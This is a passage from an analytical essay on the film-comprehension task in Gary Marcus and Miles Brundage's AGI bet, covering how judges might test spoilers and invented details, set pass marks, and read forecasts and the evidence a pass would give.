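The same care applies to Crowe's wife. She does not answer him, but he is wrong to think she has grown cold towards him. An AI that missed the twist could not reveal it. It would probably write the second opening, and a judge checking only for spoilers would pass it. Marcus and Brundage guard against this by also requiring the AI to say what the twist was, and the two answers together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

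What counts as a spoiler depends partly on convention. Cole tells Crowe his secret about halfway through the film, but the trailer had already given it away. A practical check would be to show the summary to people who haven't seen the film and ask them to guess the twist. None of the film tests described so far requires a spoiler-free summary, so they don't measure this ability.

### Making nothing up

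Invented details can have several sources. A model that receives one frame every few seconds may fill the gaps with what usually happens in such scenes. If its training data included the novel the film is based on, it may report a scene from the book that the director cut.

The nearest measurement is the contradiction rate in Shaar and colleagues' test, the share of all listed claims that an answer contradicts. For Qwen3.6, it was 16.7% with video and subtitles and 12.8% with the screenplay. It was 9.9% with silent video alone, but those answers also contained far fewer of the required claims. Comparing recall with the contradiction rate gives roughly five correct claims for every three wrong ones in the best video result, and about five for every one for Qwen3.8 with the screenplay.

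These rates leave out much of what the bet forbids, because the model that graded the answers ignored anything outside the list of claims. An answer could describe a car chase that never happened without losing a point. To measure invention properly, a test would have to split a summary into separate statements and check each against the finished film rather than the screenplay, since directors change things during shooting and editing. None of the film tests described here does this for a summary of a whole film.

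Read literally, the ban on "making up anything that didn't actually happen" allows no errors. A full summary might contain 40 checkable statements. If each had a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the summary would have only a 67% chance of being free of errors. In Zaranis and colleagues' test, even people who had just watched a film got about one in six pairs of statements wrong.

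## When the task would count as done, and what that would show

Marcus and Brundage left most of the unspecified details of their version of the film task to a panel of judges. They did not say how many films an AI must watch, how many questions it must answer or how many it may get wrong.

### The panel and its budget

Under the terms they published, Marcus and Brundage choose the judges by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. Marcus told a reader in the comments on the post that he is not one of the judges.

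The judges have to decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost by the end of 2027. As a guide, the two men suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The computing budget would hardly limit an attempt at the film task. A 112-minute film is about 620,000 tokens, so at, say, $10 per million tokens, a model could process it about 160,000 times. The limit on labour is tighter. Ten person-weeks is about 400 hours, which is enough to connect a captioning model to a language model. But people could watch only about 210 films of that length in that time, and annotating them would take longer.

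This allowance is for getting an AI to do the task. The two men set no budget for testing the AI, and the panel would almost certainly need a much cheaper procedure than the full comprehension challenge.

A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, for instance because there is no money in it. This protects Brundage from losing over a task that no company bothered with, but it means the judges have to decide what the AI of 2027 could have done. For films, they could test this by taking the exact models available on 31 December 2027 and showing them films that open in early 2028, provided that the companies still offer those models.

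The two men allow some tailoring because nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay without ever having seen a film. They rule out a "completely bespoke system" for a single task, and ten separate systems for the ten tasks. Many possible systems fall between these extremes, and small choices in how a system is set up can greatly affect its score. In the test ARC-AGI-3, an AI explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard software for connecting a model to the test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next.

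A film panel that insisted on one way of supplying the film could underrate a model just as badly. It would do better to let whoever enters the model choose how to give it the picture and sound, within the budget.

### How many right answers are enough

The film task has no pass mark, unlike the task of converting mathematical proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the setup of the proof task, Marcus and Brundage added that AI should convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that take limited further reading to connect to them.

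Suppose the panel borrowed this one and asked 20 questions about a film. If an AI gets each question right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right with probability *p*²⁰. The table compares this with a more lenient mark of 16:

| Accuracy on each question | All 20 right | At least 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | under 0.01% | 6% |
| 82% | 2% | 72% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.7% |
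| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% |

Human experts scored 82% in Bamman and colleagues' test of Hollywood films, and the best model scored 61%. At those rates, the experts would fail a 20-question test 49 times out of 50 if they had to answer every question correctly. They would usually pass if 16 correct answers were enough, and the model would usually fail. Bamman's questions were multiple-choice, so a panel asking open questions would have to work out its own pass mark.

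Answers about the same film are not really independent, since a viewer who misses the twist will probably get several questions wrong. For a given average accuracy, this concentrates the errors in fewer films and makes perfect scores more common than the table suggests.

The number of films matters at least as much as the pass mark. In the comments under Marcus and Brundage's post, one reader objected that a single success can be a fluke and that the bet "seems open to cherry picking". If an AI that is 95% accurate gets 20 questions on each of five films, it has an 89% chance of a perfect score on at least one film and a 0.6% chance of a perfect score on all five. Whether it passes therefore depends almost entirely on which of these the judges require.

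Marcus and Brundage use the word "reliably" in the tasks on novels and code but not in the film task. But they introduce the novels task as similar to the film task, so a single success, which could be luck, is probably not enough. The judges should choose several films in advance and count all the results.

### An ordinary viewer or no errors

The wording gives some support to a standard of no errors at all, because the film task bans all invention, while the obituary task bans only "obvious hallucinations". But Marcus and Brundage list the film task among the four that "one might expect of ordinary adults", and the insights they ask for into novels are only ones that would be clear to ordinary people. Marcus's 2022 definition of artificial general intelligence requires reliability at least comparable to a human's, which is well short of perfection.

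The ordinary viewer is the better standard, because hardly any adult could meet the other one; people forget names and confuse scenes. The ban on invention should still count. Someone who has forgotten a scene can say so, while an AI may confidently describe a scene that isn't in the film. Judges could deduct more marks for a confident falsehood than for an omission, whether from a person or an AI.

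Marcus may also overestimate ordinary viewers. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem, a member of the website Physics Forums, suspected that most people would find the four "ordinary" tasks harder than Marcus expects, and pointed out that nobody uses them to measure human intelligence. The panel could test this by showing the film once to, say, 30 adults and having graders mark their answers and the AI's without knowing whose were whose. The AI would pass if it did at least as well as the typical viewer. This test keeps the anonymous comparison from Paritosh and Marcus's game but needs far fewer rounds.

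Some questions about a film have no agreed answer. Near the end of *No Country for Old Men* (2007), the killer Anton Chigurh confronts a woman in her house, and the film then shows him leaving. One reader of the bet said viewers disagree about whether he killed her. Marcus replied that he did not expect machines "to be magic", and that he would accept "hard to say" followed by the considerations on each side. Another reader was sure that Chigurh killed her, because he checks the soles of his shoes on the way out, and thought that an AI that missed this could not be AGI. A judge who agreed with that reader might fail an answer that Marcus would call great. The panel would have to agree beforehand which questions are open, and for those ask the AI for evidence instead of a verdict.

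### What the parties and the forecasters say

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, and said he would not be shocked if AI reliably solved none. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged this forecast correct but thought that AI could "perhaps pass the reading comprehension task".

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The next day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called OpenAI's model impressive and said it would be great to see whether it could make progress on any of the ten. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at one. He expected Astra to do best in "verifiable domains", where answers can be checked mechanically, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Explaining a film is much closer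 to an open-ended task.

Others thought AGI had already arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the model and trained it on Nvidia's chips. The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test. Marcus answered Huang by referring to the ten tasks.

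His count of approximately zero is one party's estimate, and it now looks too low for mathematics. Within days of these exchanges, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. This is the same kind of work the bet requires, though it is only one proof and the bet's clarification asks for 20 papers from different areas. By August 2026, Litt had conceded a separate bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

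Marcus has a stronger case on films, because the models that researchers have tested on whole films do clearly worse than people. But those models are not the strongest available, and an older model's low score doesn't show that a newer one would fail. The best evidence would come from showing a leading model several newly released films and having judges compare its explanations with those of ordinary viewers. None of the film tests described above did this.

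Brundage's own forecast is much bolder. Taylor records that in 2025 he expected, "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. He could be right and still lose the bet, since he needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten tasks. An AI that beat people at only seven would still be superhuman in most respects, if the tasks are the measure.

In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* page showed a 99% forecast that before 2030 AI would be able to watch a film and say accurately what is going on, which is the 2022 version of the film task. A month later, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage. The two forecasts are compatible, mainly because the first is about a single task, while Brundage needs AI to pass eight out of ten. The 2022 version is also easier to pass, and the forecast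 about it allows two more years.

This last difference could account for the whole gap. A forecaster who was certain that AI would pass the film task and the six others that do not call for work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre could still give Brundage only a 17% chance of winning. Brundage would then need AI to pass just one of the remaining three tasks. If AI had an independent 6% chance at each, his chance of winning would be 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%.

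Both forecasts also predate all the whole-film tests described above. The 99% depends on what Metaculus would accept as an accurate account of a film, since a rough plot summary is much easier to produce than an explanation of every motive.

By the same arithmetic, the film task may matter little to the result. It decides the bet only if AI passes exactly seven of the other nine tasks. Only six of those nine don't involve a Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel, so at least one of the seven must. Brundage can therefore lose the bet because of the film task only if AI has produced work worthy of one of those prizes but can't explain a film to the judges' satisfaction.

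### From a film to general intelligence

A pass could be good evidence of general intelligence even if it decided nothing in the bet. The argument has four steps:

1. To explain a film, an AI has to combine several abilities: seeing and hearing, remembering two hours of events, working out what people believe and want, and knowing how the world works.
2. If the film is new to the AI, it can't get by on memorised reviews.
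3. Mainstream films can be about almost anything, so an AI that can explain any of them is competent across a wide range of subjects.
4. Competence that wide, at human reliability, is a large part of what Marcus means by "flexible and general" intelligence.

A system made of parts can have abilities that the parts produce only together, and human vision and language also depend on different regions of the brain. The first step can therefore hold even if the system that passes is a captioning model joined to a language model, neither of which can explain a film alone. Objecting to the step on the grounds that the system is a combination has more force if the system can only explain films. Marcus and Brundage rule out gluing together code from existing libraries in the programming task but put no such restriction on the film task, though they let the judges decide how general a successful system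 is.

One objection to the second step is that mainstream films are formulaic, so an AI that has absorbed thousands of thrillers may guess that the helpful colleague is the traitor. People guess this way too, and knowing the conventions is part of understanding a film. But an AI that has only guessed the twist can't explain which earlier scenes take on a new meaning because of it. Judges can tell guessing from understanding by asking for those scenes.

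One reader of the bet worried about the third step, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Because companies compete to beat well-known tests, the reader wanted to inspect how a system represents the world and reasons about it, instead of relying on what it does. New films offer some protection, because nobody can train a model on answers that don't exist yet. But a company could still train a model on questions about a great many older films, and that model might explain new films very well without being any better at unrelated work. The limits of $1 million and ten person-weeks are meant to cover adapting a system to the task, and it is unclear whether the judges would count training that a company had already done for its general product.

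The fourth step is the weakest, because AI's abilities are so uneven. An adult who can explain a film can almost certainly also plan a trip or learn a card game, but an AI that can explain a film may not be able to do either. A company whose model solved the Navier–Stokes problem might have no model that can explain why an audience laughed. The AGI Society adds that abilities spread over several systems are not abilities of any one of them, and the Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model than Astra.

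How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how likely an AI without general intelligence would be to pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is generally intelligent, and that it would pass 95% of the time if it were and 50% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, a pass raises the 20% to about 32%, while a failure lowers it to about 2%. These numbers are only an illustration, but if a task is easy for people and a narrower system might also manage it, failing is strong evidence against general intelligence and passing is weak evidence for it.

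If the judges required 20 right answers out of 20, failing would be weak evidence that an AI isn't generally intelligent. A generally intelligent AI with 95% accuracy would fail 64% of the time. Even if other AIs passed only one time in ten, a failure would lower the probability that the AI is generally intelligent from 20% to just 15%.

To account for uneven abilities, Marcus and Brundage require an AI to complete eight of the ten tasks. They call that "strong evidence" of generality but make no such claim for the film task alone. Eight successes are much harder to explain by one narrow skill, but the ten tasks are not a balanced sample of what people can do. None is physical, and seven consist entirely of reading or writing text, code or symbols. Only the film and video game tasks clearly require an AI to follow events it sees or hears. Brundage would win even if an AI failed both, as long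 as it passed the seven written tasks and made a Nobel-calibre discovery.
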